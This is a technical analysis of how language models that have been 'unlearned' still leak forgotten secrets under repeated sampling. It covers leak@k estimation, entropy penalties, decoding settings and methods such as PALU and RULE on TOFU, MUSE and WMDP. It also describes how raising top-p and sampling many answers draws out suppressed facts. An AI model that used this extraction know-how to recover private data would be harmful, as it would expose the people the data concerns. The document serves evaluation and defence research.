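Suppose a tester wants to estimate leak@2 and samples five answers to a question, one of which leaks. The five answers form ten pairs, and four of those contain the leaking answer, so the estimate is 0.4.

It would be simpler to put the observed leak rate directly into the formula 1 − (1 − q)^k, but the result would be too low on average. With an observed rate of 1/5 and k = 2, this method gives 0.36. The observed rate is sometimes above the true rate and sometimes below it. Because the formula's curve flattens as q rises, overestimates of q raise the result less than equal underestimates lower it.

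Counting pairs avoids the bias. Each pair is two independent answers from the model, so its chance of containing a leak is exactly leak@2. Averaging over all ten pairs keeps that expected value and reduces the noise. The same argument works for any k up to the number of sampled answers.

ROUGE-L gives graded scores, so there the estimate is the average of the highest score in each group. If the five answers score 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the highest score is 1 in four pairs, 0.5 in three, 0.2 in two and 0 in one. The estimate of leak@2 is therefore 0.59. For n scores sorted from lowest to highest, s_1 to s_n, the general formula is

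leak@k ≈ Σ_j s_j × C(j − 1, k − 1)/C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of groups in which s_j is the highest score.

The estimate is right on average but very coarse for a single question when k is close to n. With n = 200 answers and k = 128, the estimate is 0 with no leaks, 0.64 with one, 0.87 with two and 0.95 with three. Averaging over 400 questions smooths out most of this coarseness.

Averaging doesn't remove the scorer's errors, though. If the entailment model wrongly reported a leak in 0.5% of answers, a model that never leaked would have a leak@128 of 47%. Reisizadeh and colleagues also scored the TOFU answers with GPT-4o-mini and found much the same pattern. This is reassuring about the comparison between methods, but it doesn't show how often either scorer wrongly reports a leak.

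### The entropy penalty on TOFU

The task was to forget 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors. The table gives results at T = 1.0 and p = 1.0, and the share of questions on which the greedy answer leaked.

| | Greedy answer | leak@1 | leak@128 | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.343 | 0.288 | 0.886 | 0.359 |
| Retrained model | 0.083 | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0.155 |
| NPO | 0.190 | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.223 |
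| NPO+ENT | 0.252 | 0.246 | 0.764 | 0.229 |

NPO+ENT leaked more than NPO in every column. The gap at k = 128 is only 0.019, which is too small to mean much because, with 400 questions, the sampling error on each figure could be as large as 0.022. Retraining the models with different random seeds would add variation. The results don't establish that the penalty increases leakage, but they show no sign of the reduction it was designed to produce.

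The gap between NPO and NPO+ENT is wider for single answers than at k = 128. NPO brought leak@1 about 69% of the way from the original model's level down to the retrained model's, while NPO+ENT brought it only 35% of the way. At k = 128, the figures were 53% and 46%.

The last column, γ, is a fitted rate that describes how quickly leakage grows with k. The published values are consistent with a power law:

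1 − leak@k ≈ A × k^(−γ)

Here A is a constant, and 1 − leak@k is the expected share of questions that yield no leak in k answers. For the original model, this share falls from 0.712 at k = 1 to 0.114 at k = 128. A power law through those two points alone has an exponent of 0.378, close to the fitted 0.359.

Each doubling of k multiplies the remaining share by 2^(−γ), which reduces it by about 22% for the original model, 10% for the retrained model, 14% for NPO and 15% for NPO+ENT. The entropy penalty therefore hardly changed how quickly additional answers revealed more leaks.

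Leakage grows this slowly because some questions leak often and many others very rarely. If every question had NPO's average leak rate of 20.6%, leak@32 would be 99.9%. A model that always leaked on half the questions and never on the rest would have a γ of zero, so a low γ alone isn't a sign of safety.

### Safe under greedy decoding, unsafe over 128 answers

NPO+ENT's greedy answers contained the secret for about 101 of the 400 questions, compared with 76 for NPO, so part of its disadvantage does not depend on random sampling. The penalty could have caused this, because lowering entropy strengthens whichever answer is already most likely, but differences in how the two models were trained could also be responsible.

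NPO+ENT's leakage rose from about 25% to 76% with repeated sampling, so the entropy penalty did not fully make sampled answers match the greedy one.

NPO+ENT's leak@128 of 0.764 partly reflects its poor greedy results, since 25.2% of questions already leak under greedy decoding. If all of those questions also leak at least once in 128 samples, the other 0.512 must come from the 74.8% of questions with a safe greedy answer, so about 68% of these leaked. The same calculation for NPO gives about 69%. Both figures would be higher if some questions with a leaking greedy answer did not leak in the samples. By this measure, the entropy penalty left the gap between greedy and sampled answers almost unchanged.

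Reisizadeh and colleagues examined this gap by separating questions with safe greedy answers from those with leaking ones, and their figures match those for plain NPO. On the 81% of questions with a safe greedy answer, 10.7% of sampled answers leaked. On the 19% with a leaking greedy answer, 62.4% of sampled answers leaked, down from 100% under greedy decoding. These changes nearly cancel in the average leak rate, which rose only from 19.0% under greedy decoding to 20.5% under sampling. More than two fifths of the leaking sampled answers came from questions with safe greedy answers.

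One result weakly suggests that the entropy penalty makes answers more uniform. At T = 0.2 and p = 0.2, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, leakage rose slightly with k for every method except NPO+ENT. However, these settings leave so little randomness that sampled answers are nearly always the greedy ones, and leakage that doesn't rise with k can still be high.

### Why the retrained model scores above zero

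The retrained model was trained without the forget set, yet its leak@128 was 0.622. This score cannot come from memorised facts about the authors in that set, so it must come from correct guesses or from wrong answers that the scorer marked as right.

A model that gives 128 answers will almost certainly get an author's genre right by chance, but it is much less likely to get a full name right. For an author born in Tel Aviv, the most revealing of the retrained model's 128 answers gave the name as Amos Golan instead of Moshe Ben-David.

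A model can also answer some of the MUSE questions about news articles correctly by luck. One question is which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The retrained model gave the right number, 669, within 64 attempts, perhaps because a replacement is likely to have a similar number. It also gave the correct number of job cuts at Vodafone, 11,000, within 128 attempts. ROUGE-L recall makes lucky guesses easier because an answer gets full marks if the keyword appears anywhere in it.

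Guessing may not fully explain these results. A model with well-calibrated guesses should be right most often when it gives its most likely answer, but the retrained model was right on 8.3% of questions under greedy decoding and 16.8% when sampled. Its guesses about invented people may be badly calibrated, or the entailment scorer may be more likely to mark sampled answers correct because their text is more varied.

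NPO's leak@128 of 0.745 was 0.123 higher than the retrained model's, so it doesn't mean that the model still stored three quarters of the secrets. NPO+ENT's was 0.142 higher. For single answers, the differences were 0.037 for NPO and 0.077 for NPO+ENT. These differences are only a rough guide to what remains in the weights, because an unlearned model and a retrained one may guess differently.

The original model's results are another reason for caution. It was fine-tuned on all the authors, yet its greedy answer counted as a leak for only 34.3% of the questions. Either this small model had learned many of the facts poorly, or the scorer often rejected correct answers that left out part of the reference sentence. Either way, the test has a narrow range for detecting an improvement. The paper also gives the original model's average leak rate at T = 1.0 and p = 1.0 as 0.288 in one place and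 0.308 in another, a difference as large as the gap between NPO and NPO+ENT at k = 128.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation on news and novels

The evidence on NPO+SAM is harder to use because Reisizadeh and colleagues published its results for the MUSE news articles only as heatmaps, which show leakage by colour. There are therefore no exact figures to compare with plain NPO's score, which rose from 0.23 at k = 1 to 0.94 at k = 128 (with T = 1.0 and p = 1.0).

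Leakage on this benchmark reportedly rises sharply with k for all the models, which would include NPO+SAM. So SAM evidently did not stop the leaks, though it may have reduced them.

An earlier version of the paper gives exact figures for the MUSE questions about the Harry Potter books. These are the scores at T = 1.0 and p = 1.0.

| k | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
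| NPO+SAM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

NPO+SAM ends slightly higher, but a handful of answers could account for the difference. There are 100 questions with 200 answers each. If eight questions each had one fully leaking answer and nothing else leaked, the estimates would round to the figures in the NPO+SAM row. Eight leaks in 20,000 answers are too few to show whether SAM helps or hurts.

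Plain NPO also left almost nothing for SAM to improve here. At T = 0.2 and p = 0.2, every method in the comparison scored 0.00 for every k. Gradient difference stayed at 0.00 even at T = 1.0 and p = 1.0, which looks suspicious. A model that could still discuss the books sensibly would probably make a few lucky guesses in 128 attempts, so perfect scores may reflect damage to the model as much as successful forgetting. The comparison has no retrained model to check this against.

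WMDP gives a clearer example of low leakage from a damaged model. NPO's accuracy on the biosecurity questions stayed at 26% for every k and sampling setting because the model chose the same option every time, not because it resisted repeated sampling. A model that guessed afresh among the four options each time would have a 99% chance of giving the right one at least once in 16 answers.

When the researchers added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it 94.2% of the time, compared with 12.4% before unlearning. Its free-written answers were often gibberish or strings of placeholder symbols, and a language-model judge found almost no leakage in them. WMDP had been the main benchmark for NPO+SAM's resistance to relearning, but NPO alone leaves little leakage on it for any addition to prevent.

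### Why top-p matters more than temperature

Raising top-p increased leakage on TOFU much more than raising temperature did. As k grew, leakage stayed almost constant at T = 1.0 and p = 0.2 but clearly rose at T = 0.2 and p = 1.0. For example, when the NPO model was asked about the author from Tel Aviv at T = 0.2 and p = 0.2, the most revealing of its 128 answers contained Amos Golan, the same wrong name that the retrained model gave. When p was raised to 1.0 at the same temperature, the most revealing answer contained the correct name, Moshe Ben-David.

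Suppose, for example, that the decisive token has a 0.60 probability of being a wrong answer, a 0.20 probability of being the secret, and a 0.01 probability of being each of twenty other tokens.

| Setting | Leak rate per answer | At least one leak in 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.2, p = 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 1.0, p = 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 0.2, p = 1.0 | 0.4% | 41% |
| T = 1.0, p = 1.0 | 20% | Over 99.9% |

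The low temperature makes the secret rare, but 128 attempts are often enough to find a rare answer.

The ranking depends partly on the values the researchers chose. A top-p of 0.2 is nearly greedy decoding, unlike a temperature of 0.2. If they had compared a temperature of 0.01 with a top-p of 0.9, temperature would have been the stronger safeguard in this example. They also never tested temperatures above 1.0, which make unlikely tokens more probable than the model itself does. Their finding is best read as a warning that a low temperature alone gives poor protection.

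On the news articles, leakage rose at T = 1.0 even with p = 0.2, although top-p still had more effect than temperature. The unlearned news models must therefore have been so uncertain at some positions that no token reached a probability of 20%. This is consistent with the published samples of NPO's answers, many of which drift into unrelated text.

A low top-p looks like an inexpensive defence for someone who runs a hosted model. On TOFU's retain set, the models' performance held up well as long as either setting was low. But like adaptive temperature scaling, a low top-p fails when the secret is the greedy answer and can be skipped by anyone with the weights.

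### How one sampled token brings out the rest

Long secrets can leak at p = 1.0 because the later tokens are often likely once the model has sampled the first. To measure this, Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 500 answers to each news question at T = 1.0 and p = 1.0, then calculated the probability of each token in the leaked answers given the tokens before it.

The driving test costs £45.50. The probabilities of the 4, the 5 after it and the final digit are 0.18, 0.64 and 0.86, which multiply to 0.10. So once an answer reaches the pound sign, the chance of the full price is at most about 10%, and lower if the decimal point or the other 5 is uncertain. If the second and last digits had been as unlikely as the 4, the limit would have been about 0.6%.

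If the two leaking answers behind these figures were the only ones among the 500, the leak rate was 0.4%. Almost any test that samples one answer per question would miss a rate that low, but over 128 answers the chance of at least one leak is 40%. Most answers presumably never started to name a price, so much of the protection must have taken effect before the pound sign.

The probabilities probably overstate how readily the model completes the price, because they were measured only on answers that leaked it. Those answers are more likely than others to have begun with words that make the right digits probable. A fairer measurement would use every answer that reached "£4", including those that went on to give the wrong amount.

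Even so, the example suggests that unlearning has the most left to remove in the later digits, whose probabilities are still much higher. Halving the probability of the 4, from 0.18 to 0.09, would halve the leak rate, and so would halving that of the next 5, from 0.64 to 0.32. Plain NPO doesn't specifically favour lowering the later digits, because its loss depends only on the probability of the whole answer.

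## Why the tests of the entropy penalty disagree

In the first test, NPO with the entropy penalty and temperature scaling showed almost no variation in leakage. In the retest, NPO+ENT leaked at least as much as plain NPO. Both tests used the TOFU task of forgetting 10% of the authors but had little else in common, so both results could be right.

### The two designs

| | Scholten and colleagues | Reisizadeh and colleagues |
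|---|---|---|
| Model | Phi-1.5 | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| NPO's β | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Learning rate with the penalty | 10^−5 | 10^−6 |
| Added term for the retain set | Entropy, with a zero or negative weight | Cross-entropy |
| Temperature scaling | Yes | None described |
| Top-p | 0.9 | 1.0 in the main comparison |
| Answers per question | 1,024 | 200 |
| Leakage score | ROUGE-L | Entailment |
| Summary of the scores | Mean and standard deviation | Most revealing of k answers |

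The choice of model probably matters least, since both have a little over a billion weights.

The difference in β could matter more, because the penalty is more likely to outweigh NPO late in training at β = 0.5 than at 0.05. The penalty therefore had more scope to protect parts of a secret in the retest, if training went far enough to make the answers much less likely.

Leaving out the retain-set entropy term probably did not make the retest's leakage worse. That term raises entropy on the retained authors. Because the model uses the same weights for all authors, if the term also affected answers about the forgotten authors, it would probably make them more varied too.

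The retest's omission of temperature scaling is much bigger. If temperature scaling had switched every forget-set question to greedy decoding, NPO+ENT would have leaked on 25.2% of questions regardless of the number of answers sampled, instead of 76.4% at k = 128. The retest therefore measures the effect of the penalty alone, unlike the first test's main comparison. The same calculation gives little support for the penalty, because plain NPO leaked on only 19.0% of questions under greedy decoding.

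The change in top-p could also make a single model give different results. If the most likely token had a probability of 90% at each of an answer's 20 positions, every sampled answer would be the same at p = 0.9, but only about 12% would match the greedy answer at p = 1.0 (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12).

### What a standard deviation of zero rules out

The two leakage scores can rank the same answers in opposite order. In one 13-word TOFU answer, only the last two words, the name Moshe Ben-David, are secret. A model that repeats the sentence but changes the name to Amos Golan matches the other 11 words and gets a ROUGE-L recall of 0.85. If it answers "The name is Moshe Ben-David", it reveals the secret but scores only about 0.3.

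This matters for interpreting the first test's main result, an average standard deviation of 0.00. Rounding means that the true figure was below 0.005. If a question leaks in a share q of its answers, and each leak raises ROUGE-L by d, the standard deviation for that question is

d × √(q(1 − q))

The worst case for a tester is a leak rate of about 1%. Leaks at this rate are common enough to turn up in 128 answers but add little to the standard deviation. The table gives the largest share of questions that could leak at this rate without raising the average standard deviation above 0.005.

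| Rise in ROUGE-L when an answer leaks | Questions that could leak only sometimes, but at least once in 128 answers |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (a full true answer replaces an unrelated one) | 5% |
| 0.2 (two words in ten change) | 18% |
| 0.05 (one word in twenty changes) | 73% |

These limits are generous because they assume that all the variation comes from leaks. They apply only to the first test's settings, with p = 0.9 and temperature scaling. Even so, Scholten and colleagues' result is strong evidence against occasional leaks of long passages, but weak evidence against occasional leaks of a single word. The entailment score is meant to catch short leaks, such as a birthplace or a genre, which are often just a word or two.

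### Did the retest isolate the penalty?

A clean test would train two models identically, except that only one would have the entropy penalty. Reisizadeh and colleagues' appendices suggest that they did not do this, although the appendices describe the plain NPO model in two incompatible ways.

| | Learning rate | Retain loss | Entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO+ENT | 10^−6 | Yes | Yes |
| NPO, in the list of training settings | 10^−5 | Yes, with weight 1 | No |
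| NPO, in the description of methods | Not given | None | No |

The list of training settings appears in an appendix about a new method, RULE, so it may not describe the NPO model in the main comparison. But it does match a public NPO model in open-unlearning, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. That model has the same base model and forget set, and its name gives a learning rate of 10^−5, a β of 0.5, an "alpha" of 1 (presumably the weight on the retain loss) and 10 epochs. Reisizadeh and colleagues cite the OpenUnlearning project when they introduce their base model, so this could well be the NPO model they tested. The match isn't proof, because the collection contains models trained with many different settings.

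If that is the right model, NPO+ENT trained with a learning rate ten times smaller than plain NPO's. Both models trained for 10 epochs, so NPO+ENT's weights could move only about a tenth as far. If the description of methods is correct, NPO+ENT had a retain loss that plain NPO lacked, which should also hold back forgetting. Either way, the penalty's effect can't be separated from the effects of these other differences.

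The greedy answers fit the idea that NPO+ENT simply forgot less. Under greedy decoding, NPO closed 59% of the gap between the original model's leak rate and the retrained model's, while NPO+ENT closed only 35%, the same share as on leak@1. An undertrained model would fall short on both measures.

The penalty could have raised greedy leakage by making secrets more probable where they were already the most likely answers. However, the first test gives some reason to doubt that this was the main cause. Scholten and colleagues used a learning rate of 10^−5 for every method, and their full method's greedy answers scored slightly lower on ROUGE-L than NPO's (0.20 against 0.22). This evidence is inconclusive because ROUGE-L could have missed some one-word secrets and β also differed.

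None of this undermines Reisizadeh and colleagues' broader conclusion that unlearned models leak under repeated sampling, and the NPO+ENT model they trained did leak. But the fact that it did worse than NPO is poor evidence that the penalty does harm.

### The shape of the leakage curves

The growth of leakage with k is more informative than the amount of leakage, because a model can leak too much under greedy decoding and still give nearly the same answer every time. If the penalty had made answers almost deterministic, 128 answers would have revealed little more than one, and leak@k would have stayed nearly flat as k increased.

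Dividing the expected share of questions without a leak at k = 128 by the share at k = 1 gives the fraction of the k = 1 share that remains after repeated sampling.

| | No leak at k = 1 | No leak at k = 128 | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.712 | 0.114 | 0.160 |
| Gradient difference | 0.739 | 0.170 | 0.230 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.754 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| NPO | 0.794 | 0.255 | 0.321 |
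| Retrained model | 0.831 | 0.378 | 0.455 |

A fully deterministic model would have a value of 1 in the last column. NPO+ENT's value is far from 1 and close to NPO's.

The same figures give a minimum for the share of questions with mixed answers, some leaking and some safe. A question that always leaks or never leaks adds nothing to the difference between leak@128 and leak@1, and any other question adds less than 1. The difference is 0.518 for NPO+ENT, so at least 52% of its questions had mixed answers, compared with at least 54% for NPO. A few of these questions may appear mixed only because the entailment scorer made errors.

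NPO+ENT's average leak rate hardly changed between greedy decoding (25.2%) and sampling (24.6%), the smallest change among the eight models that Reisizadeh and colleagues compared. This seems to point the other way, but it is about what we would expect from the model's greedy leak rate. Under sampling, leak rates fell by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points for the four models with higher greedy rates and rose for the three with lower ones.

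NPO's own results also predict NPO+ENT's sampled rate quite well. Applying NPO's leak rates for questions with leaking and safe greedy answers (62.4% and 10.7%) to NPO+ENT's larger share of leaking greedy answers gives

0.252 × 0.624 + 0.748 × 0.107 ≈ 0.237

The measured rate was 0.246. NPO+ENT therefore behaved much like NPO with more leaking greedy answers.

The comparison with NPO may still slightly understate the penalty's benefit. If NPO+ENT were just an undertrained NPO model, its curve should lie between the original model's and NPO's. Its leak@1 is about halfway between theirs, but at k = 128 its leakage was 0.764, below the halfway point of about 0.81. Gradient difference had a leak@1 of 0.261, only slightly higher than NPO+ENT's, and reached 0.830 at k = 128. So the penalty may have slightly slowed the growth of leakage with k. The evidence is weak, because partly trained models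 need not fall on a straight line between the original model and NPO, and the retain loss might have had the same effect.

### Three possible causes

Weak training is the simplest explanation for why the curve did not flatten. A learning rate of 10^−6 would limit the effects of both the entropy penalty and NPO, so the model's answers may never have become much more certain.

Another possibility is that training did lower the entropy, but only along the true answers, where the loss measures it. Sampled answers that began differently could then have stayed varied. This can't explain the disagreement by itself, because Scholten and colleagues' loss measures entropy along the true answers too. It could if combined with the different sampling settings, since a top-p of 0.9 and temperature scaling would both have hidden much of the remaining variety.

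The penalty may also have made the model almost always give the secret on some questions where the secret was still the most likely answer, but this doesn't describe the model's behaviour across all questions. The results at k = 1 and k = 128 would look the same if the 25.2% of questions with leaking greedy answers leaked 95% of the time and all the others leaked 0.9% of the time. But leak@8 would then be only about 30%, whereas the published growth rate implies about 53%.

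Measuring the NPO+ENT model's entropy would help distinguish these explanations. If its entropy along the true answers is no lower than the NPO model's, the penalty failed to reduce the entropy it targets. If its entropy is lower there but not along answers the model generates itself, the problem is that the loss measures entropy only along the true answers.

### Sampling noise and training noise

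The gap between NPO and NPO+ENT at k = 128 is 0.019. To find out how much leak@k varies by chance, Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated the whole process of generating and scoring answers 25 times with one fixed model. The standard deviation was 0.0011 at k = 1 and 0.0066 at k = 128.

The table with these figures labels the model RULE-GradDiff, which combines RULE with gradient difference, but this is almost certainly a mistake. The table's average leak@128 is 0.830, while another table gives 0.004 for RULE-GradDiff. Its average leak@1 of 0.261 matches the rate reported for ordinary gradient difference. The ordinary gradient difference model leaks about as often as NPO and NPO+ENT, so its noise is probably a fair guide to theirs.

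The difference between two independent estimates has a standard deviation √2 times that of either one. At k = 128 that would be about 0.009, so the gap of 0.019 is about two standard deviations. At k = 1 the gap is 0.040 and the standard deviation about 0.0016. If the same two models were sampled again, NPO+ENT would almost certainly still have the higher leak@1, and probably the higher leak@128. Greedy decoding has no sampling noise, so its gap of 6.2 percentage points is a real difference between these two models.

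The noise figures do not measure how much the results would change if the models were trained again. A different random seed changes the order of the training examples and so the final weights, and Reisizadeh and colleagues did not report how much leakage varies between training runs. The choice of questions also adds uncertainty, although some of it cancels because both methods were tested on the same questions.

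Measuring the variation between training runs would take little computing. The initial unlearning on TOFU took Reisizadeh and colleagues about 10 minutes, and generating and scoring answers adds 40 minutes, for a total of about 50 minutes per run. If leak@128 had a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, a true gap of 0.019 would be about twice its standard error with nine runs of each method. Those 18 runs would take roughly 15 hours. They would all need the same learning rate and retain loss, with the weight on the entropy penalty set to 0 for one method and 1 for the other.

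## Other ways to change the distribution of sampled answers

The entropy penalty is meant to make a model give the same harmless answer nearly every time. Some researchers raise entropy instead, so that the secret becomes one of a great many possible answers. Others train the model on its own sampled answers. On TOFU, this reduced leakage at T = 1.0 and p = 1.0 far more than the entropy penalty did. Raising entropy might work well too, but the main experiments on it did not use repeated sampling.

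### Training a model to guess at random

Yuan and colleagues doubt that unlearning should aim to match a retrained model, because such a model often outputs made-up facts. If the forgotten person is real, other people may believe these claims, and the person may have to reveal the truth to correct them. Yuan and colleagues instead aim to match a model with random weights, which contains no knowledge and gives every token about the same probability.

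Their forget loss is the KL divergence of the model's next-token distribution from a uniform one, in which each of the K tokens in the vocabulary has probability 1/K. At one position,

KL = Σ p_i log(p_i/(1/K)) = Σ p_i log p_i + log K × Σ p_i = log K − H

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 and Σ p_i log p_i is −H. Since log K is fixed, lowering the loss raises the entropy. Yuan and colleagues average the loss over the tokens of both the question and the answer, and add an ordinary retain loss. The forget loss reaches its minimum of zero when the distribution is uniform, so it has a stopping point that gradient ascent lacks.

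Reaching this target takes much more than making the model ignorant of the answer. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so log K is about 10.4. A model that chose evenly among 100 cities when asked for a birthplace would have an entropy of 4.6, and its loss would still be 5.8. To bring the loss much closer to zero, the model would have to produce tokens that aren't cities. In one published example, the model repeated the true answer word for word after one epoch of training and produced fragments of unrelated words from the second epoch on.

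The benchmark scores were still very good. When Llama 2 had to forget 10% of TOFU's authors, only one of its answers to 300 forget-set questions implied the truth, compared with 29 for NPO with a retain loss. ROUGE-L on the retain set was 0.86, about twice NPO's 0.42. Yuan and colleagues also had Llama 3 forget 20 real people. The share of answers that revealed the truth fell from 69% to 0.25%, compared with 7.25% for NPO. Accuracy on a general trivia test fell only from 51% to 49%, whereas NPO reduced it to zero.

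These scores come from one output per question, so they can't reveal rare leaks. The entailment model was also unreliable on meaningless text, so Yuan and colleagues counted any output with a ROUGE-L below 0.1 as safe. That seems reasonable for gibberish, but it could also count a one-word leak as safe when the true answer is a long sentence.

### Raising entropy in fewer places

Pushing every token towards a random guess can damage ordinary language, so two other methods limit where the push applies. Zhang, Liu and Patras, in *Get Confused Cautiously* (2025), limit it to a small part of the model. Their method, entropy maximisation with selective optimisation (EMSO), uses no retain set. It compares two gradients for each block of weights, where a block is part of an attention head or of another layer component:

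M = cos(∇L_NLL, ∇L_EM) × |∇L_EM|/√D

L_NLL is the ordinary training loss on the forget set, L_EM is the negative of the entropy, |∇L_EM| is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and D is the number of weights in the block. A strongly negative M means that raising entropy would change the block a lot, in a direction that also undoes memorisation. EMSO updates only the two blocks with the most negative M.

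The gradient of the entropy shrinks to zero as the distribution becomes uniform, while gradient ascent keeps pushing at nearly full strength after the answer has become very unlikely. This is a better explanation of why raising entropy is more stable than the one Zhang, Liu and Patras give, which is that gradient ascent's gradient contains the factor 1/p, which becomes huge for unlikely tokens. That factor cancels because the derivative of a token's probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), so gradient ascent changes the logit at a rate of 1 − p, which never exceeds 1.

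EMSO was tested on 15,000 passages that the GPT-Neo models had memorised. The main measure, memorisation accuracy, is the share of tokens in the true continuation that the model ranks as the most likely next token. On the largest model, with 2.7 billion weights, EMSO reduced this accuracy from 0.97 to 0.70. MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human writing, fell only from 0.79 to 0.71. NPO cut memorisation accuracy to 0.13 but badly damaged the model's writing, reducing MAUVE to 0.07. Limiting the update to two blocks clearly helped. In a separate comparison, EMSO had a MAUVE of 0.60, while raising entropy across the whole model gave 0.39 and no better forgetting.

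Memorisation accuracy measures only the most likely tokens, so a score of 0.70, which looks like a failure, is weak evidence of what sampling would reveal. Suppose a model gives the true token a probability of 90% at each position of a 50-token passage. Greedy decoding reproduces the whole passage, while a sample at T = 1 and p = 1 does so only 0.5% of the time. If the probability falls to 80%, the rate is about 0.001%, and even 128 samples would very rarely contain the passage. A one-word secret, such as a birthplace, would still leak in four out of five samples at 80%. A modest rise in entropy can therefore protect long passages well under sampling but gives very short answers little protection.

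Prefix-aware localised unlearning (PALU), from Zhai and colleagues, is a better fit for short secrets because it concentrates on the decisive tokens. It uses a language model to mark the sensitive words in each true answer and acts on the first three tokens of each marked span. At those positions it takes the 5,000 tokens with the highest logits in the original model and pulls their logits towards a common value c:

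loss = (1/5,000) × Σ (z_i − c)²

A KL term keeps the predictions for ordinary words close to the original model's. PALU leaves out the remaining sensitive tokens, on the theory that the model can't complete a secret it never starts. In "£45.50", the first three tokens are the pound sign, the 4 and the 5, so PALU would act on the digits that made the rest of the price likely.

Flattening many tokens together also handles paraphrases better than suppressing a single token. Suppose the secret wording has a probability of 60%, a paraphrase 30% and everything else 10%. If training lowers only the logit of the secret wording until that wording disappears, the other probabilities keep their proportions and the paraphrase rises to 75%. If PALU succeeded completely, it would make 5,000 tokens equally likely, probably including both wordings, and none could have a probability above 0.02%. Zhai and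 colleagues found that forcing a uniform distribution was too strict, so they set c to the average of all the model's logits instead.

On the TOFU task of forgetting 5% of the authors, PALU kept Llama 2's utility at 0.624, close to the retrained model's 0.627 and above NPO's 0.592. Zhai and colleagues also report a p-value of 0.71 for PALU on TOFU's main test, compared with 0.63 for NPO. Both are far above the 0.05 threshold, so the higher figure is not evidence of better forgetting.

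The MUSE news results are more informative. PALU's score on forgotten facts was 0.44, compared with 0.60 for NPO and 0.33 for the retrained model. The paper describes this as deeper forgetting than retraining achieves, but PALU's score is higher than the retrained model's, which indicates less forgetting. Neither these results nor those from TOFU's main test come from repeated sampling, so PALU's leakage over 128 answers is still unknown.

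### One answer or thousands

A single decisive token can show how lowering entropy compares with raising it. Suppose the next token is an author's birthplace, and the model assigns probability 0.45 to a wrong city, 0.40 to the secret and 0.05 to each of three other cities. The table gives possible results of training, with sampling at T = 1 and p = 1.

| Distribution after training | Leak rate per answer | At least one leak in 128 answers |
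|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| Lower entropy: wrong city at 98%, secret at 1% | 1% | 72% |
| Higher entropy: five cities, equally likely | 20% | Over 99.9% |
| Higher entropy: 100 cities, equally likely | 1% | 72% |
| Higher entropy: 5,000 tokens, equally likely | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| Higher entropy: 32,000 tokens, equally likely | 0.003% | 0.4% |

The main advantage of raising entropy is that it doesn't matter which answer was most likely at the start. If the secret had started at a probability of 0.45 and the wrong city at 0.40, lowering entropy would have made the model give the secret nearly every time, but the last four rows would be the same.

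The disadvantage is that a low leak@128 requires far more candidates than there are sensible answers. There may be only a few hundred plausible birthplaces, so if 5,000 tokens were equally likely, most answers would make no sense. PALU limits the damage to a few positions, and Yuan and colleagues accept gibberish on the forget set. Gibberish is safe, but an outsider can infer from it that the developer has removed something.

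Raising entropy can even make leaks more likely. If NPO had already reduced the secret's probability to 0.1%, the chance of at least one leak in 128 answers would be 12%. Spreading the probability evenly over 100 cities would raise the secret's probability to 1% and the chance of a leak to 72%. So raising entropy makes more sense while the secret is still likely than after it has been successfully suppressed.

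Leak@k also gives two very different models the same score, a leak@128 of 72%. In the row with the wrong city at 98%, two or three of 128 answers would differ from the usual one, and about half of those would be the secret, so a questioner could check the exceptions. With 100 equally likely cities, the secret would appear about as often as any other city, and the questioner couldn't pick it out. The second model is therefore much safer against someone who doesn't already know the answer.

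Decoding settings can reduce the entropy of sampled answers. A top-p of 0.9 removes the secret completely when the model gives one wrong city a 98% probability, but when 100 cities are equally likely, it leaves about 90 of them, probably including the secret. Greedy decoding is riskier still, because if the secret is even slightly more likely than every other city, the model will give it every time. An operator who relies on raised entropy should test greedy answers as well as sampled ones.

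### Adding the model's own leaks to the forget set

All three ways of raising entropy act along the true answers, as the entropy penalty does, so they may miss a secret that the model words differently. Reisizadeh and colleagues deal with this directly in their method RULE (Robust Unlearning under Leak@k), which looks for the model's leaks and trains against them. On TOFU it works as follows:

1. Unlearn once with an ordinary method, such as gradient difference or NPO.
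2. Sample 20 answers to each forget-set question and 5 to each retain-set question.
3. Score the answers with the entailment model. Add the forget-set answers that reveal the truth to the forget set, and the correct retain-set answers to the retain set.
4. Train for 5 more epochs on the larger sets.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been three rounds.

In each round, the model gives 8,000 answers to the 400 forget-set questions. If the starting model leaks in about 26% of answers, as a model trained with ordinary gradient difference does, the first round adds roughly 2,100 leaking answers to the original 400. These are the wordings the model is most likely to use, so the forget loss now applies to the answers that leak.

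Sampling only 20 answers will miss many rare leaks. If a question leaks in 2% of its answers, one round has a 33% chance of catching it, and if it leaks in 0.1%, the chance is 2%. For RULE to do well at k = 128, training against the common leaks must also suppress rarer ones. This is plausible because different wordings of the same fact probably rely on many of the same weights.

### Letting part of the model collapse

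The entropy penalty's inventors also used sampled answers in their later method, partial model collapse. Model collapse is usually a fault in which a model trained repeatedly on its own output loses variety, because rare outputs drop out of the samples and are then missing from the next round of training. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues cause it deliberately on forget-set questions. As Reisizadeh and colleagues describe it, the method samples several answers to a question, fine-tunes on the one that a preference model chooses as best, and repeats.

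The preference model is essential. If each round only trained the language model to match the frequencies in its latest sample, a secret with a probability of 40% would disappear in some runs and become the only answer in others. Its average probability across runs would stay at 40%, because random sampling is not biased towards any answer.

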